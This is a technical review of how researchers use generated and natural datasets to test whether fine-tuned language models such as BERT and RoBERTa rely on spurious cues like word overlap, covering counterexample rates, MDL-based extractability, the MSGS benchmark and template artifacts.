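# Synthetic and Natural Data for Testing Whether Language Models Rely on Shortcuts

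## What a shortcut is and where test data can come from

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a property of the input that correlates with the correct answer in the training data but does not determine it. Suppose a model is trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, on pairs that usually share most of their words when the answer is yes. If the model learns only to measure shared words, it will score well on those pairs but fail on others that share words without the first sentence implying the second. Researchers look for shortcuts with artificial data, in which they control the misleading property, and with text that people wrote, in which such properties arise by accident.

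### Two tasks and the ordinary test

Much of this research uses two tasks on pairs of English sentences. In natural language inference (NLI), the task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). For example, "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" entails "The doctor mentioned the manager". In paraphrase identification, the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same, as the questions "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?" do. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) gives the first pair as typical of MultiNLI (MNLI), a large benchmark with about 393,000 training pairs, and the second as typical of Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which has about 364,000. *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI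 Models* (Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes NLI models as standard tools for checking whether machine-written text is faithful.

The usual model for these tasks learns in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict words in a very large body of unlabelled text. BERT, a 2018 Google model on which much of this research is based, was pre-trained on about 16 gigabytes of text. In fine-tuning, the model continues learning on labelled examples of one task. The researcher then measures its accuracy on held-out examples, which come from the same collection as the training examples but were not used in training.

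A held-out test detects a model that has merely memorised its training examples but cannot detect one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same correlations in the training and test data. If word overlap correlates with entailment in the training data, it also does so in the test data, and counting shared words does not lower a model's score. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) reach the same conclusion about test data from the training distribution in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of 69 papers on weaknesses in language-inference data and models.

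Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, reports an extreme case from fake-news detection. In Ax-to-Grind, a corpus of Urdu news, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. Haroon fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual BERT-type model, on 80% of the corpus and got an F1 score of 0.929 on the other 20% (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). On a second Urdu corpus, where fake and real articles both average about 165 words, the model called 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake, and F1 fell to 0.005. Haroon presents the 0.005 as an average over the two classes, but a model that gives nearly the same answer every time would average about a third on a balanced corpus, so 0.005 is presumably the score for real articles alone. Length explains the pattern well, because articles in the second corpus are long by the standard of the first, where longer articles tended to be fake.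 But the two corpora also differ in topic, one heavy with geopolitics and the other with cricket and film, so the drop in F1 alone does not prove that the model relied on length.

### Four kinds of example

Explaining exactly what went wrong in such a case requires separating the property that should decide the answer from the property that merely accompanies it. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) does this for tasks with a yes-or-no label *y*. A feature is a function that returns 1 if the input *x* has some property and 0 otherwise. The target feature *t* determines the label, so *y* = *t*(*x*) for every possible example, not only those in the dataset. In a yes-or-no version of NLI, *t* is whether the premise entails the hypothesis. A spurious feature *s*, such as high word overlap, is correlated with the label in the training data but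 does not determine it.

Each example either has or lacks each of the two features, which gives four groups. The table shows these groups for word overlap, along with a training set of ten pairs. The shortcut here is to answer *entailed* when word overlap is high and *not entailed* otherwise.

| Features present | Example | Correct label | Shortcut's answer | Pairs out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
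| Both | The doctor mentioned the manager who ran. / The doctor mentioned the manager. | entailed | entailed | 4 |
| Neither | The lawyer followed the judge. / A train arrived late. | not entailed | not entailed | 4 |
| Spurious only | The lawyer followed the judge. / The judge followed the lawyer. | not entailed | entailed | 2 |
| Target only | The infant is asleep. / A baby sleeps. | entailed | not entailed | 0 |

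The shortcut gets the four "both" pairs and the four "neither" pairs right but both spurious-only pairs wrong, so it scores 80% overall and 0% on the spurious-only group. Spurious-only pairs are counterexamples, meaning that the spurious feature is present but the label it suggests is wrong. They are also called "s-only", "weak-only", "minority" or "inoculating" examples. Their share of the training set is the counterexample rate, here 2/10 or 0.2. On a held-out test with the same mix, the shortcut would again score 80%, and that overall score would not reveal that it fails on every counterexample. This is why Lovering and colleagues report the error rate for each group separately.

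With no target-only examples, the shortcut's accuracy is one minus the counterexample rate, and counterexamples can be very rare in real benchmarks. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, searched MNLI's roughly 392,000 training pairs for those in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. They found 2,139 labeled "entailment" and 241 with another label. A model could get all 241 counterexamples wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

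Their counts also show that the four-way scheme is a simplification. Lovering and colleagues assume that the target feature never occurs without the spurious feature, though the spurious feature sometimes occurs alone. In MNLI, however, fewer than 2% of the entailed pairs have the spurious feature under this strict definition of overlap, and the rest have only the target feature. A model that scores well on MNLI must therefore have learned something besides full overlap, and the shortcut, if it has one, governs only part of its decisions.

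When the counterexample rate is zero and there are no target-only examples, the shortcut and the correct rule both score 100% on the training data. What the model learns then depends on its inductive bias, which is its preference among rules that fit the training data equally well.

### Is there a cue, does the model use it, and when would it?

Claims about shortcuts often run three questions together. Does the dataset contain a spurious correlation? Does a given model use it? Under what conditions would a model come to prefer it to the target feature? *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, fixes the boundary between the first two: a spurious correlation belongs to the data, and a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. (Which correlations deserve the word "spurious" depends on the task, and researchers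 dispute it.)

Researchers can answer the first question almost entirely from the dataset. One common check is to train a model on the hypotheses without their premises. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports this check for ELECTRA-Small, a pre-trained model, on SNLI, the predecessor of MNLI. The model reached 89.4% accuracy with both sentences, and a second copy trained on the hypotheses alone reached 61.6%. Guessing would give 33.3%. Nobody can judge an inference without its premise, so the hypotheses must contain clues to the label.

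The paper treats any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% as probably due to spurious correlations. This does not follow, because the model that saw both sentences is a different model from the one that saw only hypotheses, and it may have reached the same answers by comparing the sentences. The experiment shows only that a cue was available. Schlegel and colleagues warn that a score near chance does not prove a dataset is free of cues. For example, a check that hides one sentence cannot detect word overlap, which is a relation between the two.

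Finding out which cues a particular model uses requires an intervention. In MNLI, the odds of the contradiction label are 2.86 times as high in sentence pairs containing the word "never" as in pairs without it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) points out that this association alone doesn't show whether BERT relies on the word. In the paper's procedure, a language model proposes candidate cues as small programs that return true or false, and the procedure keeps those whose link to a label holds up in two separate parts of the training data. A language model then rewrites examples to remove the cue while preserving the relation between the sentences, and another language model checks the rewrites. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using the cue.

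By this test, BERT relied on nine of ten cues in MNLI, while RoBERTa, a similar model pre-trained on about ten times as much text, relied on six. When cues occurred together, the rewriting removed several at once, so reliance can be attributed to single cues less exactly than these counts suggest.

A cue can also be present in the data without a model learning to use it. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, examined multiple-choice questions in which the correct option came from a real document and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A classifier that saw only five surface statistics could tell the two kinds of option apart slightly better than chance (0.562 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). Xin then trained one model on the original questions and another on a version in which paraphrasing had evened out the differences between the options. Restoring an unparaphrased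 wrong option as bait lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points for the first model and 2.7 for the second, so training on the original data had not made the first model any more susceptible. This evidence is weak because Xin trained each model only once, for sixty steps, and they scored 28% and 30% on the original four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. The models had barely learned the task, so they had little opportunity to learn a shortcut to it.

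The third question is about the learner more than any finished model. Schlegel and colleagues note that a systematic failure may come from the training data or from the architecture, and a researcher cannot tell which from a single trained model. To separate the two, the researcher has to train repeatedly, changing one condition at a time. Lovering and colleagues did this by varying the counterexample rate from 0 to 50% and comparing features that differ in extractability, which is how easily a feature can be read from a model's representation of the input. Such experiments need counterexamples on demand, which is the main reason for making the data artificially.

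### Natural and generated data

Generated data is text or symbol sequences that a program produces from rules, a grammar or sentence templates. Natural data is text that people wrote, including text that crowdworkers wrote for a benchmark. Training data and test data can each be either kind. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 449 papers and classifies them along five axes. One axis is the source of the data, because it determines how much control the experimenter has and therefore what the experiment can establish.

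The studies above include examples of three of the four combinations. Hupkes and colleagues report that the fourth, training on generated data and testing on natural data, is less common. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this recently in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, though they were studying reasoning, not shortcuts. They trained language models on questions about fictional people and other invented worlds, then tested them on questions about real-world text.

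| | Natural test data | Generated test data |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural training data** | Haroon: one Urdu news corpus, then another | Tu and colleagues: MNLI, then HANS |
| **Generated training data** | Kabra and colleagues: fictional worlds, then real-world question answering | Lovering and colleagues: number sequences or grammar-made sentences for both |

HANS, in the upper right cell, is a challenge set, meaning a test set built so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers. Its templates produce non-entailed sentence pairs with high word overlap. In the lower left cell, Kabra and colleagues trained models on generated problems. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers improved their smallest model's F1 on the real-world benchmarks by 56% to 131% in relative terms. Training on worked solutions to the same problems raised scores on those problems, but the gains did not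 carry over to the benchmarks, so whether progress on generated data transfers can depend on the training method.

The table describes only the data for the task. Nearly all the models had already learned from natural text in pre-training, including those that Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned on sentences generated from a grammar. Only their number-sequence experiments, which trained a small network from scratch, used no natural language.

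Some studies also fall between natural and synthetic data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set of restaurant reviews from which the experimenters removed every review that broke a chosen pattern, so that mentions of ambiance always went with positive sentiment. People wrote the reviews, but the shortcut is planted, meaning that the experimenters created the correlation deliberately.

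Papers use different names for these kinds of data, and the names can mislead. Lovering and colleagues use "synthetic" only for number sequences and call their grammar-generated English "naturalistic", although a program produced both. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) use both "synthetic" and "quasi-synthetic" for the same design, which places pairs of real names from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, in sentence templates. Zhang and Pavlick use "synthetic" to mean text that a language model wrote, as do Hosseini and colleagues.

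That last use matters most, because such text is neither natural nor generated in the sense above. A grammar guarantees that its labels are correct. Zhang and Pavlick gave their language model a label, had it write a pair to match, and kept every pair in the right format, so nothing ensured that the labels were correct. The term "natural" also needs qualifying, because although people wrote the sentences in MNLI, crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses specifically for the dataset.

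With generated data, the experimenter sets the correlation between the cue and the label, knows the correct label of every example, and can produce groups of examples that are rare in natural text. Natural data is closer to the text a model processes in use, but it mixes the cue under study with other cues that nobody has listed.

Researchers have less control over generated data than it seems. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) reports that BERT, after training on logic problems, scored well on problems like those in its training data but had not learned the correct reasoning. It had instead learned statistical patterns that are inherent in the logic task and partly reveal the answer. The paper describes these patterns as potentially countless and very hard to remove from the training data.

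Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) show in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* how much test data that don't resemble real cases can distort a result. They studied a benchmark in which a search model must find a version of a mathematics problem that a language model has rewritten. They trained two search models from the same starting model on 6,145 examples each. One learned from pairs written with the benchmark's own published prompt, the other from pairs that an algebra program had verified. The first led by 45 percentage points on the benchmark's easiest tier. On real duplicates, in which the same olympiad problem was printed in two languages, its lead shrank to under 10 points, and the starting model, with no further training, beat both.

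## Experiments that plant a shortcut in generated data

The simplest planted shortcuts involve no language. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, trained small networks to classify sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. The target feature was one of four rules, such as "the first number equals the last". The researchers wanted to examine a common remedy for shortcuts, adding counterexamples to the training data. They suspected that counterexamples would make a model unlearn the spurious feature without making it learn the target feature.

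### Number sequences

The table shows the four groups of examples for the rule "first equals last", with sequences shortened to five numbers. The last two columns give the answers under the shortcut and under a compound rule that requires both the 2 and a match between the first and last numbers.

| Features present | Example | Correct label | "Contains 2" | "Contains 2 and first equals last" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
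| Both | 7 2 11 12 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 7 4 11 12 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spurious only | 7 2 11 12 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Target only | 7 4 11 12 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every training set began with 200,000 sequences, half "both" and half "neither", in which the cue predicted the label as well as the target did. Jha and colleagues then added up to 100,000 counterexamples (the spurious-only group) and up to 100,000 target-only examples, using ten possible amounts of each. They planned 1,200 models to cover the 100 combinations with four rules and three random restarts, but a few jobs failed, leaving 1,191. They tested each model on 10,000 sequences from each group, built from numbers absent from training so that a model could not succeed by memorising particular repeated pairs.

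Adding counterexamples to the training data reduced the models' reliance on the cue. In a regression over all the models, controlling for training-set size and label balance, counterexamples raised accuracy on counterexamples (a coefficient of 0.37) but had no detectable effect on target-only accuracy (0.03). The effect on target-only accuracy varied by rule. Counterexamples had no effect for the hardest rule, "some number occurs twice in a row". They helped for two easier rules, but by less than a third as much as they raised accuracy on counterexamples. Jha and colleagues therefore claim only partial support for their hypothesis.

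Part of the result follows from logic alone. The compound rule agrees with the correct label in every row of the table except the last, which is target-only. Only target-only examples can therefore give the model a reason to prefer the target to the compound rule, and adding counterexamples can't. Accordingly, on the two hardest rules, target-only accuracy never became high, even though adding counterexamples eventually brought accuracy to 100% on the other three groups. In practice, target-only examples are scarce. Jha and colleagues point out that templates can produce any number of non-entailed sentence pairs with high word overlap, whereas entailed pairs with no overlap probably need human writers.

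Small additions changed how the models used the 2, an effect that Jha and colleagues describe most fully for target-only examples. Before the additions, the models answered 1 when the sequence contained a 2 and 0 when it did not. As the researchers added up to about 2,000 target-only examples, or 1% of the starting set, accuracy on that group rose, but accuracy on the "neither" group stayed flat or fell. Sequences in both groups lack a 2, so a model that relies only on the 2 cannot tell them apart and can gain on one group only by losing on the other. To check this, the researchers tracked how much more often the models answered 1 on target-only sequences than on "neither" sequences. The difference did not grow in this early phase. The models had moved from "no 2 means 0" towards "no 2 means 1", which is still a rule about the 2.

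As target-only examples were added, accuracy rose on all four groups together, which cannot happen if the model uses only a rule about the 2. Adding counterexamples gave a similar but noisier pattern, and target-only accuracy rose much more slowly. A researcher who adds a few hundred examples of one kind and then tests only on that kind could therefore see accuracy improve even though the model has learned nothing about the target.

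The effect of adding counterexamples also depended on the number of target-only examples. On the hardest rule, when the training set held at most ten target-only examples, no number of counterexamples changed target-only accuracy. When target-only examples made up around 1% of the data, adding counterexamples could lower that accuracy. Jha and colleagues guess that the models had by then learned some third regularity, such as particular pairs of neighbouring numbers, that worked in training but failed in the test. They also caution that they cannot say whether the early phase ends at 2,000 examples or at 1% of the data, because they always started from 200,000 sequences.

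### Measuring how easily a model can extract a feature

The four rules differ in difficulty. To measure difficulty without relying on their own intuition, Jha and colleagues used minimum description length (MDL), an information-theoretic measure that Elena Voita and Ivan Titov had recently adapted for examining language models. MDL is the number of bits needed to send a dataset's labels to someone who already has the inputs. If a classifier quickly learns to predict the labels from the inputs, few bits are needed.

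The sender divides the *N* examples into blocks and sends the labels block by block. Nobody has trained a classifier when the first block goes out, so each of its *n*₁ yes-or-no labels costs one bit. Both sides then train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the classifier gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. After each block they train a new classifier on everything sent so far. With *S* blocks, the total is

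MDL = *n*₁ + Σₖ Σᵢ −log₂ *p*ₖ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

where *k* runs from 1 to *S* − 1, *i* runs over the examples in block *k* + 1, and *p*ₖ is the classifier trained on the first *k* blocks.

Suppose eight labels are split into blocks of two, two and four. The table gives the code length for three invented features, based on the probability the classifier assigns to each correct label.

| Feature | First two labels | Next two | Last four | Total bits |
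|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (probabilities 0.8, then 0.95) | 2.00 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Harder (0.55, then 0.7) | 2.00 | 1.72 | 2.06 | 5.78 |
| Misleading at first (0.1, then 0.7) | 2.00 | 6.64 | 2.06 | 10.70 |

Sending all eight labels without a classifier would take 8 bits. Using the easy feature saves most of those bits. Using the last feature takes more than 8 bits, because a classifier trained on two examples made confident wrong predictions about the next two.

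Lovering and colleagues used the same measure and defined the target's relative extractability as the ratio MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*), where *s* is the spurious cue and *t* is the target. If the cue is the easy feature above and the target is the harder one, the ratio is 2.94/5.78, or about 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract than the cue. Both groups measured the four number rules on 200,000 examples, whose labels would take 200 kilobits to encode without a classifier.

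| Target rule | Jha and colleagues (kilobits) | Lovering and colleagues (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 80 | 176 |
| The first number equals the last | 120 | 398 |
| Some number occurs twice in a row | 250 | 242 |

The studies disagree about which rule is hardest. They used slightly different networks, and how easily a feature can be extracted depends on the network as much as on the rule. Several of the MDL figures exceed 200 kilobits, which Lovering and colleagues traced to classifiers that overfitted the small early blocks, as in the last row of the invented example. For the hardest rules, MDL therefore partly measures how badly a network overfits when it has little data.

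### From numbers to English sentences

Lovering and colleagues repeated the number test with a fixed total of 200,000 sequences. They replaced 0, 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the training set with counterexamples and never included target-only examples. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is slightly easier to extract than the cue, the network made no errors in any of the four groups once 0.1% of its training examples were counterexamples. When the target was "first equals last", it still made errors even when a large part of the data was counterexamples.

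In the test with the number 1, the network classified target-only sequences correctly, even though no training example ruled out the compound rule "contains 1 and contains 2". It learned the simpler rule without evidence that separated the two, which is an inductive bias in the strict sense. The experiment is weaker evidence for a link to extractability, because the ratio was a little over 1 for one rule and between 0.001 and 0.002 for the other three, so the comparison is between one easy target and three very hard ones.

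For a finer comparison, the researchers wrote grammars that generate English sentences, each labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They chose three constructions:

- Subject-verb agreement, where the verb must match its subject in number.
- Negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that need a suitable context, usually a negation.
- Filler-gap dependencies, where a word such as "what" stands for an object missing later in the sentence.

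The target feature is whether the sentence obeys the rule. The cues include sentence length, tense, the presence of particular words, and whether certain nouns are singular. Combining them produced 20 datasets: seven for agreement, four for negative polarity and nine for filler-gap. The table gives one "both" sentence and one counterexample for each construction.

| Construction | Cue | Grammatical, with cue | Ungrammatical, with cue |
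|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The noun before the verb is singular | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. |
| Negative polarity | The sentence contains a negation | No student who was wrong ever resigned. | The student who was not wrong ever resigned. |
| Filler-gap | The main verb is in the past tense | I knew what he recognized yesterday. | I knew what he recognized someone yesterday. |

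The researchers fine-tuned four pre-trained models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5) on each dataset. For comparison, they also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word, starting from GloVe vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. Training sets began with 2,000 sentences, and the researchers applied the same seven counterexample rates with three random seeds each. To measure how much evidence a model needed before it stopped relying on the cue, they recorded the lowest rate at which its F-score on the test set passed 0.99.

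The more extractable the target was relative to the cue, the lower the rate of counterexamples the models needed to learn it. The rank correlation between relative extractability and this rate was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.58 for the LSTM and −0.50 for GPT-2. (A correlation of −1 would mean the two orderings are exact opposites.) When the target was easier to extract than the cue, the models learned it even without counterexamples, although the cue fitted the training data perfectly.

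The figures on Charles Lovering's web page about the study are different because they correlate relative extractability with the average F-score over the counterexample rates instead of with the required rate. These correlations are positive, since a higher F-score is better: 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2, 0.57 for T5 and 0.14 for the LSTM. By either measure, all four pre-trained models tend to do better when relative extractability is higher. The link nearly disappears for the LSTM, which had learned only 11 of the 20 tasks even when trained on the target alone, and on most of them needed a counterexample rate of 50% whatever the extractability.

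The researchers could not easily generate target-only English sentences, so they measured the target's MDL by training a model to separate "both" sentences from counterexamples, the same distinction a model must make to avoid the shortcut. They also let the whole model change during this training, so the measure captures how fast fine-tuning learns a feature more than what pre-training had already made available. The result could therefore be circular. But if the overlap between the two tasks explained it, the target's MDL alone should predict the required rate well, and its correlation with that rate was only 0.44 for BERT and 0.14 for RoBERTa. The cue's MDL alone had a much stronger correlation, at −0.71 for BERT and −0.73 for RoBERTa, and for RoBERTa it predicted the rate almost as well as the ratio did.

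The correlations also call for caution because the 20 datasets come from only three constructions and share many of their cues, so they are not 20 independent observations. Without target-only test sentences, a model that uses the target and a model that requires the target and the cue together could both reach an F-score of 0.99. T5 needed more counterexamples than BERT, but the researchers tentatively attribute this to fine-tuning T5 with an added classifier instead of its usual text output.

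Lovering and colleagues state that they have not shown the relationship to be causal. Some other property of a feature might make it both easy to encode and likely to be used by the model. They suggest testing this by first training the model on a related task, such as parsing, to make the target feature more extractable, and then checking whether the model needs fewer counterexamples.

### MSGS and the amount of pre-training

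If a model's preference depends on what it learned in pre-training, changing the pre-training should change the preference. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter* with the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS). They paired each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. The four linguistic features are the presence of an irregular past verb, an adjective, a main verb in the "-ing" form, and the control construction ("Sue is eager to sleep", as opposed to "Sue is likely to sleep"). The five surface features are sentence length, capitalisation, the presence of "the", whether "the" comes first in the sentence, and whether "the" comes before "a".

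In an ambiguous task, a linguistic feature and a surface feature always predict the same label in the training data and opposite labels in the test data. In the task shown in the table, the linguistic feature is a main verb ending in "-ing" and the surface feature is the word "the".

| Use | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | yes | yes | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. |
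| Training | no | no | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. |
| Test | yes | no | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. |
| Test | no | yes | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. |

The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between a model's answers and the labels that the linguistic feature would give. With *TP* and *TN* for correct "yes" and "no" answers, and *FP* and *FN* for wrong ones, it is

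(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

A model that always follows the linguistic feature scores 1, and one that always follows the surface feature scores −1. If a test set has 50 sentences of each class and the model follows the linguistic feature on 40 of each, the score is (1,600 − 100)/2,500, or 0.6. A score near 0 may come from guessing or from following each feature half the time.

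A model's preference between two features means little if it can detect only one of them. Warstadt and colleagues therefore added nine control tasks, one for each feature, with no competing feature present. They discarded results for any combination of model and learning rate that scored below 0.7 on the relevant control. For the same reason, they had dropped some candidate features at the start, such as whether a sentence contains two words with opposite meanings, which only the largest model could detect.

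The researchers pre-trained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and added the published RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion words. Fine-tuning these 13 models on every task and setting took 3,471 runs. In some runs, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with examples that supported the linguistic feature and contradicted the surface one.

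Most models passed the controls, including those pre-trained on little text. Models pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words failed the controls for only two linguistic features, the adjective and the control construction. Models needed far more text to prefer linguistic features than to detect them. Without counterexamples, all the models pre-trained on up to 1 billion words preferred the surface feature overall. Only RoBERTa-base preferred the linguistic feature with any consistency, and it still chose the surface feature much of the time.

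| Words of pre-training | Counterexample rate at which the linguistic feature began to prevail |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The shift was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already under way at 0% |

The choice of cue also mattered. Even with no counterexamples, most models ignored sentence length but strongly favoured capitalisation. RoBERTa-base usually ignored the word "the", even when it matched the label perfectly, and relied on features such as the form of the main verb instead. When irregular past verbs competed with capitalisation, RoBERTa-base needed ten counterexamples among 10,000 training sentences to rely on the verbs, while the models pre-trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

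The twelve new models are fairly good evidence that more text weakens the preference for surface features, because Warstadt and colleagues built all four training sets from Wikipedia articles and self-published books in about the same proportions. The evidence is weaker for the step from 1 billion to 30 billion words, because there is only one model at 30 billion, RoBERTa-base, and it also learned from news and other web text. The shift at that step could come partly from the kind of text and not only from the amount.

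### MSGS in the BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, also used MSGS to evaluate models. Teams pre-train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, to stay near the amount of language a child encounters. The organisers released MSGS as a hidden task two weeks before the deadline and gave it 20% of the final score. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports each model's mean score over the subtasks, on the scale from −1 to 1.

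| Model | Pre-training data | Mean MSGS score |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, the organisers' best baseline | 10 million words | 0.10 |
| OPT-125M, the organisers' best baseline | 100 million words | 0.13 |
| ELC-BERT, the winning entry | 10 million words | 0.29 |
| ELC-BERT, the winning entry | 100 million words | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa-base | About 30 billion words | 0.24 |
| Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 0.26 |

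These scores indicate that the preference depends on architecture and training method as well as on pre-training volume. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, was pre-trained on vastly more text than RoBERTa-base but scored almost the same. ELC-BERT, a variant of BERT in which each layer draws on all the earlier ones, scored higher than both after pre-training on 100 million words. The comparison is loose, however, because teams could choose their own fine-tuning settings, and an average of 0.26 could combine scores near 1 on some tasks with scores near −1 on others.

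A more recent review of the challenge and related studies, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), is less favourable to the small models. Bazin and colleagues report that the large majority of first-round entries preferred surface features, and that the winner on 100 million words had only a weak linguistic preference. They count the winner on 10 million words among the models with a surface preference, which is hard to reconcile with that model's score of 0.29 in the organisers' table. The two accounts may average over different tasks, so the direction of that model's preference remains unsettled. They also note that MSGS measures a model's preference, not whether it has mastered any particular construction. They list MSGS as a benchmark for the first round only.

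### The case for the design and its simplifying assumptions

A researcher who generates the data controls the counterexample rate, knows every correct label, and can also show that the model was able to learn either feature. BERT and T5 exceeded 99% accuracy on all 20 of Lovering and colleagues' targets when trained on the target alone, so when they followed the cue instead, it was not because they were unable to learn the target. Studies of natural benchmarks rarely include such a check. For instance, the word-overlap failure that prompted these experiments could in principle have occurred only because BERT cannot represent who did what to whom.

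The control depends on an artificial setup with one cue and one target, in which the target predicts the label perfectly. Jha and colleagues concede that real language tasks never meet this condition. Lovering and colleagues reply that their definition of a feature can cover several cues. Their lexical cue is present if any word from a set appears, much as many unrelated words give away the label in NLI. This answers only part of the objection, because a set of words that all point to the same label still behaves like one cue, and the experiments don't include conflicting cues or a target that predicts the label imperfectly. In some natural datasets, human annotators disagree about the label.

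Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the features are also much simpler than entailment, which requires syntax, word meaning and knowledge of the world. They add that RoBERTa-base, despite its overall linguistic preference on MSGS, still relies on surface patterns in tasks such as NLI. A favourable score on MSGS therefore does not predict that a model will avoid shortcuts in a natural benchmark. They think the likely reason is that complex features take more pre-training to learn and to prefer, which would extend the trend they found to features they did not test. Experiments that plant cues in real text avoid some of this simplicity but give less exact control.

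### Regularities that nobody planted

A program that fills in templates can also introduce patterns its author did not intend. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, showed this in an earlier test of whether LSTMs represent syntax. The test used seven types of sentence, most of them with different relative clauses ("the cake that the baker baked", "the baker that baked the cake"). Its designers trained a model further on a few sentences of one type and measured how much less surprising the model then found new sentences. If surprise fell more for sentences of the same type than for other types, they concluded that the model had recognised the shared structure.

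Kodner and Gupta ran the test on two models that could not be using syntax. One predicted each word from at most the three words before it. The other was the original LSTM, further trained on sentences with shuffled words. Each showed the supposedly syntactic effect on six of the seven types. The templates had left other clues, such as the word pair "that the", which is common in one type of relative clause and absent from another. Limiting the templates to plausible sentences had also given each type its own typical vocabulary.

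The effects were smaller than in the original study, so syntax may have contributed to the original result. Kodner and Gupta reply that the test had no minimum effect size, so its designers would have drawn the same conclusion from either model. They suspect that word order and vocabulary together account for the larger original effect, but they did not test a model that had access to both. They recommend running a model without syntax on every template-based test before drawing conclusions about syntax.

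*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) finds the same weakness in BLiMP, a widely used set of generated sentence pairs in which a model should prefer the grammatical sentence. In four of its six groups on subject-verb agreement, the subject comes directly before the verb, so a model that only tracks pairs of adjacent words could choose correctly. In the other two, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence.

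Lovering and colleagues' agreement sentences have that regularity too. Their template places the subject first, followed by one or more phrases such as "of the lawyer", and then the verb. A model could reach an F-score of 0.99 by matching the verb to the first noun, without any notion of a subject. That score would show that the model had stopped relying on the planted cue, but not that it had learned the grammatical rule the researchers call the target. The researchers partly anticipate this problem by disclaiming any general conclusion about the constructions and treating each dataset as one pair of features with a certain relative extractability.

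MSGS guards against this better, because Warstadt and colleagues generated the training and test sentences from different templates. In the training sentences shown earlier, the main verb is the first verb, so the rule "the first verb ends in '-ing'" would fit as well as the intended one. In the test sentences, the main verb comes last, and the first-verb rule always gives the wrong answer. Most models scored near the maximum on the control tasks, which also use new templates for testing, so they had not learned such a rule on those tasks. Where a task depends on knowing particular words, such as irregular verbs, the training and test sentences also use different words.

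In the ambiguous tasks, a model that followed the first verb would give the same answers on these test sentences as a model that followed "the". MSGS therefore includes further sentences, built from the test templates, in which the linguistic and surface features agree. A model that follows either feature will answer these correctly, but one that follows the first verb will not. This check rules out alternatives that fail when the template changes, but it would not detect reliance on a regularity shared by both sets of templates.

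### Preferences that change with the grammar and the training schedule

Even with clean templates, the preference an experimenter finds may depend on the grammar they choose. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025), in *GCG-Based Artificial Languages for Evaluating Inductive Biases of Neural Language Models*, revisited an earlier study of which word orders language models learn most easily. These experiments use the same reasoning as those with a planted shortcut, although they don't plant one. Researchers train a model on artificial data, observe which pattern it favours and call the result its inductive bias.

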